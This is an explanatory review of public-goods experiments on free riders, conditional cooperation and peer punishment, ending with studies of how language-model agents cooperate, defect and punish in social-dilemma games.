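Most of these experiments change several members' types at once or rearrange a whole session. Two experiments in *The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* tested the effect of a single member. One, with 96 people, varied what participants learned about an uncooperative member's contributions while controlling for the group's total. The other, with 84 people, compared one uncooperative member with one cooperative member. The uncooperative member lowered cooperation both among people who mostly look out for themselves and among people who care about how others do.

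This suggests that people may react to an identifiable free rider as well as to a lower average, as the player in Wolff's example does. If they do, the same amount of free riding could do more harm when one person gives nothing than when several people each give a bit less.

A dependable contributor can have the opposite effect of a free rider, as the formulas for unconditional cooperators imply. According to the review *When cooperation begets cooperation*, Weber and Murnighan found that some players contribute consistently whatever the others do, and that their presence leads others to give more, and more often.

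Being in a bad group may not make people less cooperative in their next one. Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016), in *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, formed new fixed groups from people who had previously played either with the same partners or with changing strangers. The mix of these two backgrounds did not affect cooperation in the new group. This fits the jump in contributions after a restart. But the experiment did not vary how many free riders people had met before, so it didn't test whether repeatedly meeting free riders makes people less willing to cooperate later.

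### The number of free riders depends on the payoffs

Many people free ride in one game and cooperate in another, although we have so far treated free riders as a kind of person and asked how many of them a group can tolerate. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation* that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait."

The experiment used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses whether to cooperate and the other sees that choice before making their own. If both cooperate, each earns 500 points. If the second player defects after the first cooperates, the second earns more than 500 and the first earns much less. Participants stated how they would respond to each possible first move in eight games with different payoffs. They learned no results until the end, so they could not become disappointed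 in other players before then.

The 2022 version of the paper reports results for 106 online workers and 143 students in Nottingham. Here are the four games in which mutual defection gave each player 400 points.

| Second mover's gain from defecting | First mover's loss | β needed to cooperate | Conditional cooperators, online workers | Conditional cooperators, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 460 points | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
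| 100 points | 320 points | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 300 points | 460 points | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 300 points | 320 points | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

The third column comes from Fehr and Schmidt's theory, where β is how much someone dislikes being ahead. In the theory, a second mover returns cooperation if her β is larger than a threshold, which is her own gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the other player's loss. Fewer people should therefore cooperate as the threshold rises, and among the online workers, the share who cooperated fell each time it rose. The students' results fit the theory a little less well.

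In each of the eight games, between 40% and 55% of the online workers free rode, depending on the payoffs. Only 13% free rode in every game, and another 13% cooperated conditionally in every game. Among the students, 19% always free rode and 10% always cooperated conditionally. Everyone else switched strategy at least once.

Some of the switching could be random error by selfish players, who would make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. To check this, Baader and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 97 second movers each made decisions in 64 games, enough to estimate each person's preferences separately from their errors. About two-thirds gave significant positive weight to the other player's earnings. Only 12% always chose whatever earned them the most.

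Types look more stable when the payoffs stay the same. Baader and colleagues cite a study by Volk and colleagues that measured people's types in the same public goods game three times over five months. Half of the participants chose the same type of strategy every time, and 71% of these were conditional cooperators. Volk's result supports the design of the one-bad-apple experiment, which measured types in one session and used them in another with similar payoffs, but it gives no reason to expect people to keep their types in a game where free riding pays much better.

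A larger temptation to defect therefore harms a group in two ways. It turns some conditional cooperators into free riders, and the remaining cooperators then cooperate less because they see more free riding. So we can't assume that a game with different payoffs will have the same number of free riders, or that a group playing it could tolerate as many.

### Gradual harm or a threshold?

None of these public goods experiments shows a tipping threshold. De Oliveira and colleagues found that cooperation falls gradually as selfish members replace cooperators. Kurzban and Houser (2005) also found less cooperation in groups with more free riders, but they identified the free riders from their behaviour in the same game, so part of the link follows from how they classified people. Gächter and Thöni compared sorted groups with random ones. That comparison shows that group composition matters, but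 it can't show how many free riders it takes to cause a collapse.

These results don't rule out a threshold in larger populations. A group of three can only have 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% selfish members. If cooperation in a population of hundreds collapsed at 10% defectors, an experiment with groups of three would not show it. Fifteen rounds may also be too short to reveal a collapse that starts slowly.

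There is some reason to hope that cooperation survives longer interaction. Mao and colleagues (2017) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas over a month and found a minority of "resilient cooperators" who kept cooperating although it cost them money. Such people could stop the decline in cooperation partway, much as unconditional cooperators do in the models. But the game had two players, so a cooperator could respond directly to the partner who defected, whereas in a public goods game she can only respond by giving less to everyone.

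The best-known experimental threshold comes from a different kind of game. Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups settle on a shared convention and then introduced a committed minority that always used a different one. Once the minority reached about 25% of the group, it could overturn the convention.

That was a coordination game, in which people do best by choosing the same thing as the others. Nobody gains by breaking the convention alone, so a minority has to be large enough to make switching worthwhile. After the switch, people coordinate just as well as before. In a public goods game, a player earns more by defecting from the start, even if everyone else cooperates, and a group that switches to defection is worse off. A contributor keeps giving because she cares about the others or believes they will respond, and the 25% figure doesn't show how many free riders it takes to undermine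 that concern or belief.

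## Does punishment restore cooperation, and at what price?

Peer punishment lets a player pay to reduce another player's earnings, so a cooperator can respond to a free rider without giving less to everyone else. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested it with 112 students in Zurich, using the standard four-player game.

Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw how much each of the others had given and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and the cost rose to 30 tokens for ten.

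A little punishment is enough to make free riding unprofitable. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, she earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 she would have earned by contributing everything too. If each of the others then assigns her one punishment point, at a cost of one token each, her earnings fall to 30.8. But a player who cares only about money has no reason to spend that token on someone she will not meet again. If all four players were selfish and knew it, nobody would expect punishment and nobody would contribute.

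The table shows what people actually gave, in tokens.

| | All ten rounds, no punishment | All ten rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of people gave everything in the last punishment round, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without punishment. Punishment also stopped the decline in reshuffled groups, but people there never settled on a common amount. The most common contribution in their last punishment round was 15 tokens, which only 14% of them gave.

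### When the option appears or disappears

Some sessions allowed punishment only in the first ten rounds, and others allowed it only after that. Contributions changed immediately after the switch. In reshuffled groups that lost the option, giving dropped in round eleven and was just under 2 tokens by round 18. In reshuffled groups that gained it, giving had fallen to about 2 tokens before it jumped in round eleven, and it reached 13 by round 20.

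Part of the upward jump could be a restart effect, because the experimenters announced a "new experiment." The drop is better evidence, since a restart alone should have raised contributions. Learning from past earnings can't explain the drop either, because these players had not yet played a round without punishment. They must have worked out in advance what its absence would mean.

Players also had less information in the condition without punishment, where they learned only the group's total contribution. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a longer version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report two more sessions without punishment in which players saw individual contributions. They gave the same amounts as players who saw only the total, so the extra information probably did not cause the difference between the conditions.

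### Why it works on a mixed group

Punishment gives selfish players a financial reason to contribute. In fixed groups, people who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to reduce earnings of 44 tokens to about 14. The most persistent free riders, who gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment, gave 10 to 12 tokens more when others could punish them. An AI delegate acting only to maximize its principal's earnings would have the same reason to contribute if it expected someone to punish it for giving too little.

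Conditional cooperators then see higher contributions and have a reason to keep up their own. Fehr and Gächter note that without punishment, people who want to discipline a free rider can only defect too. Punishment lets a few of them raise selfish players' contributions, and everyone else responds to that.

Punishment also works against imperfect matching, because it makes giving a bit less than everyone else unprofitable. In fixed groups, each token that someone gave below the others' average brought her about 0.42 extra punishment points. Someone who gives 10 tokens when the others give 15 each saves 3 tokens by holding back, but loses almost 7 to the extra punishment.

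People usually gave more after others had punished them. In fixed groups, 89% of punished people who had given less than their full endowment raised their contribution in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In reshuffled groups, 78% did, by an average of 3.8. Some of them might have given more anyway, because an unusually low contribution is often followed by a more ordinary one. Comparing rounds with and without punishment avoids this problem.

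### Why people pay to punish

In a fixed group, punishing can be profitable. If it makes a free rider give 4.6 more tokens in the next round, every member, including the punisher, gets 1.8 more tokens from the pot. A punishment point costs 1 token, so a punisher who caused the whole increase alone would already have gained more than she spent. When groups are reshuffled in a session of 24 people, she has only a 13% chance of meeting the same free rider in the next round, so her expected return from an increase of 3.8 tokens is about 0.2 tokens.

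People still punished in reshuffled groups. Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions, described in the 1999 version, in which nobody met the same person twice. The 48 people in those sessions punished low contributors as heavily as people in the other reshuffled groups did, even in the last round, so they can't have done it in the hope of future cooperation.

Fehr and Gächter think people punish out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine that they and two groupmates had each given 14 to 18 francs, then met a fourth member who had given 2. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the three had given only 3 to 7 francs, it was 4. The meeting was imagined, so the answers don't prove that anger made people punish in the experiment, but they do fit the finding that punishment grew with the gap between the free rider's contribution and the others'.

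### How few punishers can hold a group

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, one free rider is enough to end cooperation in the standard game, partly because contributors dislike earning less than she does (α measures this dislike). When players can punish each other, the same dislike makes some contributors willing to pay to reduce her earnings. Fehr and Schmidt call these people "conditionally cooperative enforcers."

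Let *c* be the cost of taking one token from another player. Suppose that *n*′ of the *n* players are enforcers and that the rest are completely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt prove that everyone can contribute fully in equilibrium if each enforcer's β, her dislike of being ahead, is at least 1 − MPCR (0.6 in the standard game) and

*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*n*′ − 1)(α + β)].

The requirement on β ensures that an enforcer is willing to give when everyone else gives, and the inequality means she dislikes earning less than others enough to carry out her threat to punish.

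Suppose a group of four has three selfish players and one enforcer, who has an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. She can take five tokens from someone for every token she spends, so *c* is 0.2. The condition holds because this is less than the right-hand side, which is 4/15, or about 0.27. Everyone is supposed to give 20 tokens, but one of the selfish players gives nothing.

| | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
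|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 44 | 19 |
| Enforcer | 24 | 19 |
| Each of the other two | 24 | 24 |

The enforcer spends 5 tokens to take 25 from the free rider, who ends up with 19 tokens instead of the 32 she would have had by contributing. If she expects this punishment, she contributes, and the enforcer never has to spend the tokens. The threat of punishment lets a group cope with three selfish players when one would otherwise have been enough to ruin it.

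Using the mix of types they had estimated from other games, Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of random groups of four contain enough enforcers to sustain full cooperation in the Zurich experiment. Without punishment, at most 2.6% of groups could sustain it. The prediction is roughly right, since eight of the ten fixed groups in the experiment came close to full contributions. But it is fragile, because the calculation gives enforcers a β of exactly 0.6, the lowest value the proof covers, and a slightly lower value would exclude all of them.

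The proof also covers only selfish players who defect one at a time. If all three gave nothing, the enforcer would have 8 tokens and each of them would have 28, and she would not have enough tokens to bring them down to her level. Nobody contributing is also still an equilibrium, as it is in the game without punishment. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people would naturally settle on full contributions, since these give everybody the same earnings and the highest total.

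### A limit on the number of selfish players

The condition has a consequence for larger groups. When an enforcer spends *c* to take one token from a free rider, she closes most of her gap with the free rider but falls *c* further behind every player who doesn't punish. If there are too many of those, punishing leaves her further behind overall. Rearranging the condition shows that it can hold only if

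*n* − *n*′ < 1/*c*.

This means the number of selfish players has to stay below 1/*c*, however much the enforcers dislike earning less than others. If each token spent on punishment takes five from the punished player, a group can have at most four selfish players. If it takes three, the group can have at most two. At the five-to-one rate, a group of 20 would need at least 16 enforcers, or 18 if their α were 4. A few enforcers can therefore sustain cooperation in a small group, but in a large one nearly everyone has to be willing to punish.

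It isn't clear that real people face this limit. It comes from the assumption that an enforcer compares herself with every other player, including contributors who leave the punishing to her. Someone who is angry with the free rider might not care how she compares with the others. Fehr and Schmidt expected moderate changes in group size to matter little, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody with a very high α.

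### Earnings over ten rounds and fifty

Higher contributions don't always leave people with more money, because punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the person punished. In round one of the Zurich experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from round four onwards, and reshuffled groups only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the gain was roughly 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones, partly because cooperation had collapsed in the groups without punishment.

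The more punishment raises contributions, the more a group can spend on it and still gain overall. In the standard game, each extra token contributed raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens. Punishment raised average contributions in the fixed groups by 9.5 tokens per person, which is worth about 23 tokens a round to a group of four. If each token spent on punishing takes three from the target, the group's earnings fall by four tokens. At that rate, the members could together spend almost 6 tokens a round on punishment before losing the whole gain.

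Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that groups often earn less with punishment in short experiments, but their earnings tend to improve over time as people cooperate more and need to punish less. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether a longer game would make punishment worthwhile by having fixed groups play either 10 or 50 rounds. In the 50-round version, people with the option to punish contributed more and earned a lot more than those without it. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that people rarely have to punish because everybody behaves well for fear of being punished.

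Cooperation weakened near the end of the experiment. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some people risked cooperating less, and others punished because nobody could retaliate later.

### The ratio of harm to fee

Punishment can be too weak to stop the decline. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) varied how much each token spent on punishing took from the target. People contributed more when each token took more. When a token took a lot, groups contributed nearly everything and ended up better off. When it took too little, contributions decayed as usual, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment because they had also spent tokens on punishing.

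Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the fee for punishing and the harm it did. Cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the harm was high, but people earned the least in that case, because punishment destroyed more money than the extra cooperation produced. A high ratio of harm to fee seems to be necessary for stable contributions in short games, but it also makes each use of punishment more destructive.

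### When people punish the cooperators

In the experiments described so far, punishment mostly hit free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this pattern depends on where people live. They ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishing took three from the target.

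In some cities, people punished only those who had given less than they had, but in others they were just as harsh on people who had given the same amount or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this second kind antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. The definition is a little broad, because it includes someone who gives 2 tokens and punishes someone who gives 3, although neither is cooperating much.

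Punishment widened the differences between cities. Average contributions ranged from about 25% to 58% of the endowment without punishment, and from 29% to 90% with it. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, and in some of these cities punishment did not raise cooperation at all.

Antisocial punishment weakens the threat against free riders. If people also punish those who give a lot, a free rider can't protect herself by giving more. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their giving less for each punishment point they received. The correlation was very strong (−0.87) but rests on only 16 cities. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. This correlation doesn't show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment.

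### Revenge

Some antisocial punishment is revenge. In pooled data from the 16 cities, people who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but cooperators were the obvious suspects.

Nikiforakis (2008) let people see who had punished them and respond directly. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment. The Zurich experiment had prevented this kind of retaliation by hiding who punished whom, which may partly explain its success.

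Engelmann and Nikiforakis raise a similar doubt about the 50-round result, because the experiment limited the punishment strategies people could use. In their own long experiment, punishment raised earnings when nobody could avenge it, but when people could retaliate, earnings did not improve over time compared with groups without punishment. The version with retaliation seems closer to real life, because people who deal with each other for a long time usually know who has punished them.

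### Leaving the work to others

Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone gains when a free rider starts contributing but only the punisher pays. In the example with one enforcer, the two contributors who didn't punish ended up with 24 tokens each, and the enforcer had 19. Contributors who never punish free ride on her punishment, and if she notices, she might stop punishing just as conditional cooperators stop contributing.

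Unlike contributors, who pay in every round, punishers pay only when someone misbehaves. If the threat works, people who would punish earn the same as people who wouldn't, so they have nothing to resent. The problem is worst at the beginning, when free riding is common and punishing is expensive, or in a population where new free riders keep arriving.

### 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments changed only one or two features of the game, so it is hard to tell which features matter most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20), number of rounds (1 to 30), the MPCR, and whether players could chat. The study ran 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without, with 7,100 people recruited online.

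In the first 320 versions of the game, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully, groups averaged 0.71 without punishment and 0.63 with it, a fall of 11%. In 40 new versions with more groups each, the fall was 5.5%, and the margin of error barely included no change.

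People in these games gave far more without punishment than people in Zurich did, so punishment had less room to raise contributions. An increase of 7 percentage points is 1.4 of each person's 20 tokens, which in the standard game would earn a group of four about 3.4 tokens a round. If a token spent on punishing destroys four tokens in total, spending just one a round would leave the group worse off. The average loss is therefore weak evidence about groups whose cooperation is collapsing.

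The estimated effect of punishment on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, though the extremes partly reflect chance. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that only about a third of the variation between versions of the experiment reflects real differences in how punishment works, so the true range must be narrower. It is still too wide to expect punishment to help or hurt just because it did so in one well-known experiment.

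To find out which features of the game matter, they trained a statistical model to predict a group's earnings with punishment, given those features and what similar groups earned without punishment. They then shuffled the values of one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on how well punishment works |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Helps consistently |
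| Money starts in the pot, and players withdraw it | 18% | Helps if players can withdraw any amount, hurts if they must choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Helps consistently |

Chat may help because players can agree on how much everyone should give and who deserves punishment, which should reduce arbitrary or vengeful punishment. Longer games with chat had less benefit when players could see each other's earnings. Seeing that free riders or non-punishers earn more may discourage people from enforcing cooperation.

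No single feature determines whether punishment helps, and people are bad at judging how the features combine. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the new versions, and the model's predictions were more accurate than those of all 553 people. As a group, the academics did no better than the public.

Two of the findings conflict with earlier experiments. The ratio of harm to fee had a large effect in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment but hardly affected the predictions here. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the ratio, or that the model may have picked up chance patterns in its training data. Another possible explanation is that punishment fails below some ratio and works above it. A model that mostly adds up linear effects could miss that jump, and 20 test settings are not many for detecting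 it.

The results also conflict on whether punishment helps more in longer games. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that punishment left players better off in long games, and their players couldn't chat. Alsobay's games lasted at most 30 rounds and started from much higher cooperation, which may be why more rounds didn't help there. Alsobay and colleagues don't single out group size as important, which is mild evidence against the strict limit on selfish players that Fehr and Schmidt's condition implies.

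### Would people choose to live with punishment?

People in these experiments could not choose whether their group had punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), participants chose in each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first, but over time nearly everyone moved to the group with sanctions and contributed almost everything.

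The people who chose sanctions at the start were probably more cooperative than average, so punishment may not have caused their early success. The later arrivals are more informative, because many had been free riding in the other group. Unlike the free riders in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, they could follow the cooperators only into a group that would punish them, and they contributed once they joined.

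Groups can also expel free riders. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), members could vote to expel each other, and contributions rose to nearly the full endowment. These groups also earned more than groups without the vote. Expelling a free rider removes her low contributions from the average that conditional cooperators respond to, but it works only if the group can keep her out and she has something to lose by leaving.

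Talking costs less than either. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) found that an anonymous chat room raised cooperation almost as much as face-to-face conversation, although nothing forced people to keep their promises. Letting people exchange only numbers had no overall effect, so the benefit must have come from something they could say in words, such as an explanation, a promise or a complaint about someone who broke a promise.

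## Do AI agents behave like conditional cooperators?

A self-serving minority of AI agents could make cooperation decay only if the cooperative agents respond to what they see others do. Researchers test this by having large language models play social dilemmas. They put the rules in a text prompt, ask the model for its choice, add the results of the round to the prompt and ask again.

Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The results are good evidence of how such agents can behave, but weak evidence about the agents people use today.

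### Two models in one group

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) contains the closest test of a defecting minority. It mixed two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o, which usually answers straight away, and o1, a reasoning model that works through many written steps before it answers.

Groups of four agents played ten rounds. In each round, an agent either kept 100 points or put all of them into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally, so the MPCR was 0.5. Li and Shirado gave the agents no goal in the prompt and did not tell them how long the game would last. They ran 100 groups for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents, including groups with only one model.

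In a single round, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. Groups made up of one model stayed close to these levels for all ten rounds, whereas cooperation in groups of people decays. In the mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less and less, and its contributions fell faster the more o1 agents there were, as a conditional cooperator's would. The unmixed groups could not have shown this, because conditional and unconditional cooperators make the same choices when everyone contributes.

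o1 was not a strict free rider either. It contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, so the two models moved towards each other. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%, an average of 57.5%. If both had matched the group fully, they would have met at that average and stayed there. The average instead ended below 50%, so GPT-4o must have come down further than o1 went up.

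Replacing two GPT-4o agents with two o1 agents therefore directly lowered the average by about 37.5 percentage points. The agents' reactions then lowered it by at least another 7.5 points net. GPT-4o's own decline was larger than that, because o1's increase offset part of it. If o1 had risen to 40%, for example, GPT-4o would have had to fall below 60% to bring the average under 50%.

One result looks much more dramatic than this. Over ten rounds, the all-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups gained 740, which is 81% less. Neither kind of group was mixed, so the 81% doesn't measure the damage o1 does to its partners. The totals also seem to exclude the endowments, because four agents who always contribute gain exactly 4,000 points beyond theirs. With the endowments included, the o1 groups finished with about 40% less than the GPT-4o groups.

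GPT-4o may also have cut back for a reason other than reciprocity. After each round, the prompt listed the agent's own earnings as well as the others' choices. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps before a single-round choice, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, although there was no earlier behaviour to respond to. GPT-4o seems to give generously until something prompts it to work through the payoffs, and a round with poor earnings might do that too. In an all-GPT-4o group hardly anyone defects, so no agent sees what defecting would have earned it. The experiment can't separate this explanation from reciprocity, a problem economists also have when studying people.

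Reasoning did not turn every model into a free rider. With extended thinking on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 single-round trials, compared with 99 without it. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, contributed in only 23.

### Fifteen rounds with a choice of rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with groups of seven agents, all using the same model. They adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between groups with and without sanctions.

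In each of 15 rounds, an agent chose a group and then how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it among the members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back 0.23 tokens for each token it put in. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. Agents saw anonymous records of earlier rounds, and the prompt again gave them no goal.

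Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time.

| Model | Average contribution | Pattern | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Increasingly cooperative | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | Increasingly cooperative | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | Increasingly cooperative | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | Increasingly cooperative | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | No change | 0.71 |
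| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | No change | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | Unstable | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | Unstable | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | Increasingly defecting | 0.60 |
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |

The two unstable models had only one run each because of the cost, so their pattern may be partly due to chance. The other models had five runs each.

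Only o1-mini shows the familiar human decline, with contributions that eventually reached zero. But its explanations suggest ordinary free riding rather than disappointment with the other players. In one, it wrote that the others had been giving around 10 tokens, so it would earn the most by giving nothing. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

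The two steady versions of o3-mini do not fit the conditional cooperation model, because they kept giving about half of their tokens whatever happened. A free rider would exploit them without making them give less, so they would slow the decay of cooperation, as unconditional cooperators do.

### Agents that seldom punish

People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Except for GPT-4o-mini, the cooperative models used rewards almost exclusively. This worked well enough among copies of one model that all contributed, but the results give little reason to expect these agents to discipline a newcomer that contributes nothing.

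o3-mini at high reasoning, which punished the most relative to rewards, earned 37 tokens a round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put the payoff from universal free riding at 40. The group contributed more than half of its tokens and still ended up worse off than if nobody had given anything, presumably because each token spent on punishment destroyed four in total.

Models can punish. Li and Shirado told each model that it had given 50 points and its partner had kept everything, then offered to take 30 points from the partner for a fee of 6. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted in all 100 trials and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 92. GPT-4o accepted in only 13, although it almost always punished someone who had harmed a third player. The reasoning versions of these models punished a partner less often. Models are probably more likely to punish when asked directly about one offender than when given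 a list of seven agents and a choice between rewards and punishments.

### Newer models that look after themselves

More recent models cooperate much less when told to pursue their own earnings. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from the older generation. The experimenters prompted each agent to maximise its own points, so these agents are close to the self-serving delegates described at the beginning.

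In single-round games, all the newer models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in some games but free rode in around 80% of its public goods choices.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, and they see the last three rounds.
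- **Reputation.** Agents meet new partners each round and see what those partners did before. In a fuller version they also see how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents can hand their choice to a mediator, whose rules are public. It can cooperate for them if everyone hands over the choice, and defect for them otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, so that defecting costs more than it earns.

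The agents themselves proposed and voted on the terms for mediation and contracts. The public goods game had three players and an MPCR of 0.5. The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if all defected and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated. In the public goods game, this percentage is also the share of choices that were cooperative.

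| Arrangement | Public goods game | Public goods game after selection | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| Repetition | 33% | 99% | 59% |
| Reputation | 17% | – | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 10% | – | 23% |
| Mediation | 47% | 100% | 70% |
| Contracts | 88% | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The first and last columns cover every combination of the six models equally. For the middle column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to better-performing agents. This selection removed the little cooperation there was without any arrangement, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removed the models that spoiled cooperation for the others.

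The repeated game provides evidence that recent models cooperate less when they meet defectors. After selection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned almost exactly the payoff for full cooperation, so they must have been cooperating with whoever remained. If those three had always cooperated in the original mixed groups and the other three models never had, half of all choices would have been cooperative. Only a third were, so the cooperative models must have held back there. This is inferred from average earnings, which do not show how quickly they held back or how many defectors it took.

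The agents probably cooperate for a different reason than a fair-minded person would. In the public goods game, about 90% of their explanations mentioned maximising their own earnings, and they seldom mentioned fairness. They cooperate because it raises their own earnings, like the selfish players in Ambrus and Pathak's theory who give early so that others will give later. Such an agent stops once it no longer gains from cooperating, and a single persistent defector is enough to cancel the others' gain, as in de Oliveira and colleagues' groups of three.

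Repetition worked far better with two players, where an agent can respond to a defector without hurting anyone else. The agents achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 33% in the public goods game.

Reputation was the least effective arrangement, although it should help agents single out defectors by letting them see whom they are dealing with. When co-players had defected in the previous round, agents defected against them 80 to 100% of the time. But unlike conditional cooperators, agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet.

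Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation among the rest when partners keep changing. An agent that defects against a known defector gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner has to judge whether it was punishing or exploiting someone. Fuller records should have made this easier to judge, but they made cooperation rarer still. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the comparison covers only one or two versions of each arrangement. The reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret the histories, so a better design might work well.

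### When agents remember more

In all these experiments, agents could see only a few rounds of history or played short games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four games of up to 500 rounds with seven open models, each playing against one or two copies of itself. They told the agents to aim for the highest total over time and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

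When agents could see no past rounds, they mostly defected, and cooperation in the public goods game was close to zero. Showing them a few past rounds raised cooperation a lot. Showing them more then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Llama 4 Scout, for example, cooperated in 82.6% of its public goods choices when it saw two past rounds, but in only 45.8% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher whatever the agents could see.

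Liu and colleagues think the decline in cooperation starts with an occasional stray defection. Another agent retaliates, and both moves stay in the prompt until the history no longer reaches back to them. Holding on to old impressions slowed the decline among people in Zurich, but the agents' long memories keep old defections in view. If this explanation is right, a defector could influence the others long after it has left or started to cooperate.

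Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history mattered, and not just its length, by replacing the real history with an invented record of cooperation while keeping the prompts equally long. Cooperation largely recovered, which is good evidence that the history agents see affects how they act. The test resembles comparing two rows of a strategy-method table, because the past behaviour changes while the model and the payoffs stay the same.

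It is weaker evidence of reciprocity. The history included every player's choices, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts. An agent that merely continued the pattern would also cooperate after a cooperative record and defect after a bad one. This difference may not matter much for predicting how a group would respond to defectors, but it would matter for choosing a remedy. Hiding or shortening the record might do more to get a pattern follower to cooperate than reassuring it about the other agents' intentions.

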